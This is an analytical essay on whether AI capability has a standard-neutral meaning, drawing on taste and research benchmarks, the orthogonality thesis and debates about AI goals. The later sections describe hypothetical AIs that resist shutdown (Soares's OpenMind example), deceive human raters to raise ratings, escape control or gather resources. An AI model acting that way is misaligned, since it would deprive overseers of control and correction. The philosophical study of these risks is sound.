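An average of many votes can be very stable even if the voters agree little with one another. In *TasteBench* (2026), a benchmark about food, 627 ordinary consumers rated various products. Their agreement was 0.077, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The typical consumer preferred whichever of two products the rest of the panel liked better only 65% of the time. Yet the panel's average ranking had a reliability of 0.825 when the researchers compared one half of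 the panel with the other.

The best AI model picked the panel's favorite 66.1% of the time, slightly more often than the typical consumer, so it is good at predicting average taste. But someone who loves bitter chocolate isn't making a mistake when the panel prefers sweet chocolate.

Other tests rely on experts. In OpenAI's GDPval (2025), experienced professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's work with another professional's, without knowing which is which. The standard is what people in the occupation consider good work. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 71% of the time. When the test came out, the best model did at least as well as the professional in just under half of the comparisons.

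The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a reasonable client would accept an AI's work on real freelance projects as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system met this standard in 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Although both tests compare AI with paid professionals, their best scores in late 2025 differed by a factor of nearly 20. Most of that gap probably came from the difficulty of the projects, but a client and a colleague may also want different things.

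A *rubric* is a written list of what a good answer should contain, with points for each item. For HealthBench (2025), OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for judging answers to medical questions, and a language model checks each answer against them. A rubric makes the standard public, but someone still has to decide how many points each item is worth. Suppose one answer warns of a rare danger in language few patients would understand, and another is clear but omits the danger. Which one scores higher depends on whether the rubric gives more points for the warning or for clarity.

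Adding a criterion can also change how good the same work looks. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six models read seven recent papers on language processing and propose small follow-up experiments. Another system then tried to run all 415, and three AI models judged the results. The judges considered 194 of the experiments (47%) sound, valuable and new. They considered only 73 (18%) to also be non-obvious and go beyond the original paper.

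The models had some trouble anticipating the judges' standard. A model's top-ranked experiment was the judges' favorite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke could not show that the models' rankings were better than choosing the experiment each model wrote down first.

### Research taste as saved computing time

Scientists often disagree about which of their colleagues have good taste in research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but measures only the last two. Researchers can dispute which problems are interesting, but once they have a fixed problem and a way to score solutions, they can measure how quickly someone makes progress.

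TasteVal has eight problems from AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model being tested describes experiments in words, and a separate AI system, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs the experiments. This makes the result depend as little as possible on the tested model's programming skill. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on a single processor.

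Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. If a model needs 20 hours to reach the score that the expert reached in 40, it has twice the expert's taste. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 by this measure, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

This standard favors speed. The table compares two imaginary researchers with an expert who took the full 40 hours. It sets the expert's final result at 1 and a very basic solution at 0.

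| Researcher | Hours to match the expert | Final result | Taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Thorough | 20 | 1.5 | 2 |

The quick researcher has twice as much taste, but the thorough one ends up with a much better solution. Jaffe and Sherburn report both kinds of score. Measured by computing time, the best models' taste has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, while their final results have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

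The humans would do better by other standards of taste. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

A standard based on originality might not separate people from machines. None of the 540 solutions by AI models contained a component new to the scientific literature, and none of the experts' solutions did either.

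### The case against a neutral meaning

These examples suggest an argument that "more capable" has no neutral meaning for some tasks:

1. To say that one system is more capable than another at a task, one needs a standard for judging what they produce.
2. For some tasks, informed people who agree on the facts hold different standards.
3. Some of these standards rank the same two systems in opposite orders.
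4. Nothing that all these people accept settles which standard to use.
5. For these tasks, therefore, "more capable" has no meaning that is neutral between them.

Ranking essays clearly requires a standard. People plausibly hold different standards, but this needs evidence in each case. A 71% agreement rate between experts doesn't establish it, because they could share a standard but apply it carelessly.

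The editors probably rank essays in opposite orders less often than the argument implies. Both would rate an essay full of false statements and broken sentences poorly, so their standards together still give a partial ordering of essays.

The most controversial claim is that nothing settles the dispute. Some philosophers believe that standards of good writing or good reasoning can be correct whatever people think of them. If so, one editor may be wrong. The dispute would then be more like the one about the long proof, except that the editors have no agreed way to check who is right. A tester who needs a score before the dispute is settled still has to choose one editor's standard.

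The conclusion therefore applies only to particular tasks and particular pairs of systems. It does not imply that all standards are equally good, or that a model that writes gibberish is as capable as any other.

### Meeting any standard once someone states it

The best reply is that competence is the ability to satisfy any standard once someone has specified it. If one editor wants an essay that settles a question and another wants one that opens it up, a good writer can write both. The editors will still disagree about which essay is better, but they can agree that she is more capable than a writer who can produce only one kind.

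The Kpelle anecdote supports this reply. The person who sorted the objects both ways showed that they could meet either standard, and nobody had to decide which way of sorting was clever.

Sternberg's work in Tanzania gives the reply some support from a larger sample. His team tested 358 schoolchildren, taught them for five to ten minutes about each kind of problem, and tested them again. The correlation between the first and second scores was only about 0.3, compared with about 0.8 for 100 children who had no lesson. The second scores also predicted the children's performance on other mental tests better than the first scores did. Sternberg suggests that the children were not used to Western tests and gained from learning what the testers expected. However, the lessons also taught useful skills, so they did more than explain what counted as success.

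TasteVal includes a similar comparison on four of its problems, where Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that their solutions would be scored but not how. Claude Opus 5.0's taste fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few problems, neither drop was statistically significant. If the drops are real, about half of what TasteVal normally measures depends on having a clear standard to aim at.

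But stating a standard is not always enough to convey it. Scribner gave Kpelle villagers problems like this: all stores in Kpelleland are in a town, and Mr. Ukatu has a store in Kpelleland, so is his store in a town? In earlier research, villagers had done no better than chance on such problems. Scribner carefully explained that they should answer only from the information given, and helped them through several examples.

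Afterwards Scribner asked the villagers to make up a problem of the same kind. A tailor offered one about a man whose son is up a palm tree cutting nuts. The man hears a sound and has to find out whether a nut fell or his son did. This problem takes reasoning, but it has several good answers, such as going to look or listening for another sound. It resembles traditional Kpelle riddles, in which the most persuasive argument wins and people need not agree on a best answer. Scribner concluded that her instructions had not conveyed what was special about her problems. She suspected that the villagers cared more about giving a clever reason than about saying yes or no.

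The reply therefore needs a rule for when a standard counts as specified. If one sentence of instructions is enough to specify it, the tailor was not very competent at logic, but if the tester has to keep explaining it to him until he understands, the tailor may never have been tested.

Even if we accept the reply, we still need weights, because one writer may satisfy only editors who want short essays and another only editors who want funny ones.

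### Choosing between standards

Sometimes the task is to decide which standard to use. A magazine may ask a consultant what kind of essays it should publish, and a government may ask an AI system how to weigh the interests of people alive today against those of future generations. We can still measure competence at this task if the client supplies a standard for choosing, such as the number of subscribers. But people can dispute that standard too, as well as any further standard used to choose it.

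The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this difficulty for AI in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). He distinguishes research that tries to improve a score, ordinary experimental science, and conceptual work that resembles philosophy. He considers conceptual work the hardest to evaluate because there are fewer experiments or clear scores to check it against.

In *Building AIs That Do Human-Like Philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith argues that advanced AI systems will face philosophical questions that people have not answered for them. He wants them to answer in ways people would endorse on reflection. He also separates the ability to do this from the disposition, since a system could be able to predict what people would conclude but not answer accordingly.

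The reply can accommodate "what people would endorse on reflection" because that is a standard. By that standard, a system is competent if it can reach the conclusions people would reach after thinking long and carefully. Nobody can check this directly, but the same is true of many claims about what somebody would do.

The problem returns if careful people reach different conclusions. Suppose that after years of thought, Alice concludes that future generations matter as much as her own, while Bob concludes that they matter much less. A system might predict both conclusions perfectly and argue for either of them better than Alice or Bob could. It would satisfy any standard that someone specified, but that would not settle whose conclusion the government should act on.

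Much of philosophy can still be done well or badly by standards that most philosophers share, such as noticing contradictions, drawing out consequences and finding the strongest objection to one's own view. Systems could differ enormously in these skills, but two that were equal in all of them could still choose differently between Alice and Bob. It would then be misleading to call one more capable because it made the choice we like.

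### Intelligence as a term of praise

Some philosophers think the problem lies in the concept of intelligence itself. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Making Intelligence*, call it a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling people open-minded describes how they respond to new evidence and also praises them for it. Calling people intelligent likewise describes what they can do and implies that the ability is worth having.

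Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that values enter AI benchmarks when people choose the tasks and when they decide what a valid test should predict. SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, averages scores on eight tasks to measure general language understanding. HELM, a later collection, includes a test for recognizing abusive language because its designers considered this socially important. Such choices can also reinforce themselves. If popular benchmarks suit neural networks, researchers put more work into neural networks, which then do even better on the benchmarks than alternatives that received less work.

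Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, focuses on how people have used the concept of intelligence. Aristotle argued that those with more reason should rule and that those without it were slaves by nature, and European colonists later justified conquest in similar terms. In 1923, the psychologist Carl Brigham used the US Army's intelligence tests to rank races. He later admitted that his analysis was baseless, but by then it had contributed to stricter immigration laws.

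This history is a good reason to be suspicious when a ranking of intelligence flatters the people who made it. It doesn't show that the tests measure nothing, and Cave writes that the misuse of the concept does not discredit the whole science of mental testing.

Some psychologists reply that researchers should replace the everyday concept of intelligence with a statistical one and study only Spearman's *g*, the common factor in test scores, because its boundaries can be found by observation. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li answer that *g* covers only the most general level of ability, and researchers still disagree about how to divide up the more specific levels. They add that psychologists defend intelligence tests by showing that scores predict health, education and success at work, which matter because people value them.

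That answer is right about why anyone would want the measurement, but it doesn't make the measurement a matter of opinion. People invented chess because they enjoyed it. Somebody who prefers football may find a chess rating useless, but the rating still predicts who will win. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li accept that benchmarks provide facts about how systems perform. Their argument is strongest against calling the best performer the most intelligent.

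A more modest reply is that researchers can adopt a shared standard to compare results without claiming that it is the only correct one. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, find this approach in *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal by Morris and colleagues for grading progress towards artificial general intelligence. They object that the proposal is not neutral, because it favors tasks that people value for more than economic reasons and leaves out physical tasks without explaining why.

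The modest reply can hold despite this objection if researchers state such choices openly, but the choices still affect the results. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, proposed testing a machine by sending it into an ordinary American home to make coffee. A robot that did this would pass his test, but its rating under *Levels of AGI* would not improve. It would move closer to meeting OpenAI's definition, which concerns economically valuable work, only if making the coffee had economic value.

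## What arguments about AI and goals assume about intelligence

The definition of intelligence also affects arguments about whether advanced AI is dangerous. Several of these arguments assume that intelligence and goals are separate, so they depend on a concept of intelligence that applies to agents with very different goals.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) argued for what he called the *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. An extremely intelligent AI might have no goal except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like this than one with human values.

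He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is irrational, but says the man could still be very intelligent, because he might be excellent at getting what he wants.

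In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually all domains of interest. Those domains presumably include thinking about which goals are worth having. If intelligence is defined by success at goals, an AI that was excellent at counting sand but very bad at ethics could therefore be highly intelligent without being a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

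### Is the thesis true by definition?

If intelligence is just skill at reaching goals, a bad goal cannot make an agent less intelligent, so the orthogonality thesis can seem empty. Armstrong accepts in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis would be "trivially true" of an AI with a separate, built-in utility function, because one could replace that function with any other.

However, the definition doesn't prove that such agents can exist. We can define speed without mentioning color, but that doesn't show that there could be a fast blue horse. Armstrong therefore argues separately that such agents are possible. If some goal were incompatible with high intelligence, neither training nor evolution could produce a capable agent with that goal. Even a rich human society determined to achieve the goal would have to fail. Armstrong finds this very hard to believe, and it seems unlikely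 for most goals.

Some people still reject the thesis. Armstrong mentions the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that, to be consistent, every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all other agents. If Gewirth is right, and if intelligent agents have to be consistent in this way, a superintelligent sand counter would leave people alone.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. Developers choose how to train their systems, and most of them don't want to build an AI whose goal is to count grains of sand. Armstrong thinks the thesis is useful to them mainly as a warning that making an AI intelligent is not enough to give it good goals.

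The phrase "any level of intelligence" also makes sense only if intelligence comes in levels. To say that a sand counter and a paperclip maker are equally intelligent, we need a scale that covers both goals. Armstrong defends a narrower thesis, that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any final goal. This thesis requires only a rough idea of what counts as highly intelligent.

### One word with two meanings

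Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for AI as a threat to human survival switches between two meanings of "intelligence". They set out that case as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic possibility, and people could not control it.
2. An AI of any level of intelligence can have any goal.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore threatens humanity's existence.

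Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if the first is about *general* intelligence and the second is about *instrumental* intelligence. General intelligence is the kind people have, and a superintelligence would have more of it. It includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. For example, someone brought up to count grains of sand might eventually question whether to keep doing it. Instrumental intelligence is only the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal.

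The argument might still work if a single meaning of "intelligence" made both premises true, but Müller and Cannon cannot find one. If both premises are about general intelligence, it is no longer clear that a superintelligent AI could have just any goal, because it might think about its goal and change it.

If both claims are about instrumental intelligence, it is unclear why people would lose control of AI. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beats the best human players but threatens nobody, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To be dangerous, it would have to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that could work this out couldn't also realize that some things are more important than winning at Go.

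| Meaning of "intelligence" | Could people lose control? | Could it have any goal? |
|---|---|---|
| General | Yes | Doubtful, since it could question its goal |
| Instrumental | Doubtful, since it might not see beyond its task | Yes |

### Thinking about a goal and changing it

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) agrees that a superintelligent AI could think about its goals, but doubts that it would often change them. Suppose an AI that wants to make paperclips considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals. Since it still wants paperclips, it will choose the goal that leads to more of them, which will usually be the one it already has.

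There are exceptions, in which an agent's current goal gives it a reason to adopt a new one. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip-maximizing AI switches to protecting ecosystems, and promise 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The paperclip maximizer would then switch, because that leads to more paperclips. Bostrom similarly suggests that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others would trust it.

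Häggström therefore sees all intelligence as instrumental, including the ability to reason about ethics. He also distinguishes being able to consider a statement from being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent AI is less likely to conclude that the Moon is made of green cheese. Likewise, he argues, an AI that cares only about Go would not conclude that killing all humans has "negative utility", because to this AI the phrase means only winning fewer games.

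This last step is unconvincing. People who say it would be bad to kill everyone are not talking about Go results, and a superintelligent AI would know that. But Häggström doesn't need this step, because the AI could understand exactly what people mean, agree that killing everyone would cause terrible suffering, and not care.

Much of Müller and Cannon's online discussion of their paper with critics was about this distinction. One critic asked readers to imagine being in a simulation where one game of Go decides whether all the real people outside go free or suffer forever. A person in that position would cheat, bribe and break promises to the simulated characters, and would not be stupid to do so. The critic suggested that an AI that cared only about Go would treat real people the same way.

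Another critic believed in objective moral truths but thought an AI could know them and keep making paperclips. Müller and Cannon answered that the orthogonality thesis, as they interpreted it, implies that an agent cannot even consider whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. A critic replied that, under the thesis, agents can consider anything but need not be moved by it. This reading seems right, since Bostrom says the thesis could be true even if some beliefs can motivate action on their own.

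A third critic offered AIXI as an example of a superintelligent agent that never changes its goal. Others answered that AIXI can't reason about its goal. AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, so the ability to question one's own goals adds nothing to that score. Anyone who considers this ability essential to intelligence has to reject the measure or add to it.

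The distinction between considering a goal and changing it largely answers the charge that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. We can give the word a single meaning, such as being better than people at every kind of thinking, including ethics, whenever the agent tries. An AI with this ability whose goal is to count sand could write an excellent essay against counting sand if someone offered it more sand, and it could also escape people's control. The second premise is then that having this ability does not determine what the agent wants.

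Müller and Cannon can still object that people sometimes change their goals after thinking about them. But people want many things at once, so someone who gives up a career to spend time with their children may be letting one desire outweigh another. An AI with only one final goal has no other final goal that could outweigh it. This reply doesn't settle whether real AI systems will have a single final goal.

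Häggström admits that his reply would fail if three things were true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them makes the agent act on them. He doubts that all three are true, but gives it some probability. He adds that even if they are, we might not be safe. If morality required maximizing pleasure, a perfectly moral AI might replace people with something that feels more pleasure.

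### Working out what one's goal is

The arguments so far assume that the AI knows exactly what its final goal is. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that this is unrealistic for any complicated goal. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't settle whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometers long, or paperclips so flimsy that they snap in use. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the AI will have to use its intelligence to work out part of what its final goal is.

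The idea that an AI could learn new final goals seems to face a problem that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If an AI changes its final goal for a reason, that reason must come from some deeper goal, which was its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the AI has learned nothing. Petersen (2020) raises the same difficulty in *Machines learning values*, because judging between final values seems to require a further standard.

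Petersen answers that an agent can judge its goals by *coherence*, which means making its beliefs and desires fit together as well as possible. A goal that both requires and forbids tiny paperclips, for example, has to change somehow. Petersen thinks coherence is too formal to be a goal itself. Scrooge does something close to choosing a new goal when he learns to value good company over money. We could say that he always wanted happiness and has found a better way to get it, but "happiness" is so vague that deciding what it consists of is hardly different from choosing a goal.

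Petersen also doubts that Parfit's man could be excellent at getting what he wants. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines Hortense, a woman with the same attitude to Tuesdays, who books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when Tuesday comes and will cancel. To stop herself from canceling, she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, knowing that on Tuesday she will remember the plan. If an intelligent agent tries to keep its goals stable over time, as Bostrom expects, Hortense does this poorly.

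Petersen then argues that a superintelligence might become ethical automatically. He reasons that an AI that can copy and modify itself will see no sharp line between its future self and other agents that inherit its goals. It will then see itself as inheriting the goals of its human designers, who wanted paperclips that people could use. Since those designers' goals are connected with everyone else's, the AI will try to fit everybody's goals together, which Petersen considers very close to ethics. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

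Even 30% seems too high. An AI can know what its designers wanted without wanting it too, just as people who understand evolution don't feel obliged to have as many children as possible. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out that a tyrant who wanted to maximize suffering could be perfectly coherent. Petersen also accepts that his argument doesn't cover a goal simple enough to specify completely, such as making objects of an exact shape and alloy.

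His first point is stronger, and it makes competence harder to measure. Suppose someone tells two AI systems to make paperclips. One counts only usable paperclips and makes a million. The other counts paperclips of any size and makes a trillion microscopic ones. Each has done well by its own version of the goal. To say that one understood the instruction better, we need a standard that the instruction didn't supply, such as what the person who gave it would have wanted.

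### Do capabilities generalize further than alignment?

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicts that AI systems will at some point start to work well in situations far outside their training. He expects their skills to carry over to these situations, but not their good behavior.

He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in many games and simulations. The AI learns to follow instructions in English, to let its operators remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy, but then the AI becomes much more capable. It still avoids wishful thinking, as it was trained to, but it no longer accepts being shut down, because either one would get in the way of almost any plan.

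Soares compares good capabilities to a well that many different systems slide into, because training teaches them much the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, whatever they are trying to do. But he calls the goal that a system uses these skills to pursue a "free parameter", and argues that nothing comparable pulls it towards what people want. Yudkowsky makes a similar claim in an essay for MIRI, because he thinks reality corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that general capabilities usually reduce the error that training is designed to minimise, while alignment usually doesn't.

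One objection is that developers correct a model's values as well as its beliefs. They train models on people's judgments, and raters give cruel answers low ratings. But ratings depend on what the raters notice and approve of, so a model can also raise its ratings by deceiving them.

Another objection is that a system needs enormous knowledge to be capable, but may need relatively little training to direct that knowledge towards what people want. Language models learn from vast amounts of text, then learn to follow instructions from much less human feedback. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* considers the claim that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, rather than the reverse, and suggests that the two sides disagree partly because they assume different amounts of human supervision.

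Soares says in advance that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him. This is reasonable, since benchmarks such as ETHICS mostly track general capability. But he admits that most of the warning signs he expects have already appeared, so people who are skeptical now may stay skeptical until it is too late. That makes his prediction hard to test.

### Bridges and courts

Soares's argument assumes that competence is largely the same whatever the goal. This is plausible in engineering. An engineer who wants to build a bridge and one who wants to blow it up both need to know how much weight a steel beam can hold, and either can find out if they are wrong by loading a beam until it breaks.

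Engineers can disagree about what makes a good bridge. One client may want the cheapest bridge, and another may want one that lasts 200 years. Once the client has chosen, engineers use the same knowledge of steel for either design, and a bridge that collapses on the first day is a failure in both cases.

Reforming an institution is different. Suppose a country changes its court procedures, and the average criminal case takes 6 months instead of 12, while mistaken convictions rise from 2% to 3% of the total. Alice thinks the reform succeeded, because innocent people spend less time in jail awaiting trial. Bob thinks it failed, because the courts convict more innocent people. They agree on the figures, so more data of the same kind won't resolve their disagreement.

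Reformers can correct one part of their thinking, their predictions, by comparing them with results. If an adviser predicts that cases will take 9 months and they don't, the prediction was wrong by anyone's standard. Even this correction is slow and unreliable, because a country rarely reforms its courts twice in the same way, and crime rates or police budgets may change in the meantime. Skill at predicting the effects of reforms may therefore improve more slowly than skill at building bridges.

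The other part is judging which effects are worth having, and seeing the results doesn't correct that judgment. "Better at reforming courts" combines a skill that could serve Alice or Bob with a choice between their goals. Soares's argument depends only on the skill. An AI that wanted to weaken the courts for its own purposes would have to predict what each change would do, but nobody else would have to agree that the result was good. But people who hope a more capable AI will reform the courts well can't rely on the skill alone.

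### Goal misgeneralization

The definition of *goal misgeneralization* also separates skills from goals. It happens when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) warns that future AI systems could learn goals that conflict with human interests and pursue them in situations beyond those they were trained on.

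Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often avoided the obstacles, ran past the coin and went to the end.

If we count only coins, this agent did no better than one that fell into the first pit. To call the result goal misgeneralization, we have to give the agent credit for something other than coins, such as reaching the end. The definition therefore needs a measure of competence that doesn't depend on the intended goal.

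We can't just look for a goal that fits the agent's behavior, because the agent in the pit may have been trying to fall into pits. But in CoinRun, a player has to jump over obstacles both to collect the coin and to reach the end, so we don't need to decide what the agent wanted before saying that it kept its skill at jumping.

This is harder when the two goals require different skills. Suppose developers train a model to write balanced essays, but it argues for one side when the subject is unfamiliar. Its grammar is clearly still good, but editors with different standards may disagree about whether it has become a worse writer or has only changed its aim.

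### Skills that are useful for almost any goal

The arguments about danger may not depend on a complete measure of intelligence. Bostrom's second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. These include surviving, keeping their goals from changing, thinking better, improving their technology and gaining resources. On this view, an AI could be dangerous because it was good at prediction, planning and getting resources, even if nobody could say whether it wrote better essays than a person.

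Modest goals may not do much to limit resource gathering. An AI with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could make them, count them, and then count them again. If the extra checks had no downside and no other action served the goal better, it could keep gathering resources to become slightly more certain of the count.

Something can be widely useful without being useful for every goal, though, and Bostrom himself gives some of the best counterexamples. The larva of the sea squirt swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Mechanical looms produced cloth more efficiently, but the weavers whose skills they replaced had good reason to oppose them. Bostrom concludes that we can judge one technology better than another only by reference to somebody's final values. The same problem affects POWER, which depends on how one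 weights the possible goals.

These skills also don't have to improve together. A system might predict the weather better than any person but be unable to earn money or keep a secret. Whether one system will become good at all of them depends on how AI develops, and we can't infer it from the orthogonality thesis or instrumental convergence.

Still, an argument about danger can use a much narrower standard than "more intelligent", such as whether an AI could prevent people from turning it off. Alice and Bob could agree about that even if they disagreed about how to run the courts, what makes a good essay and whether the AI's goal was worth anything.
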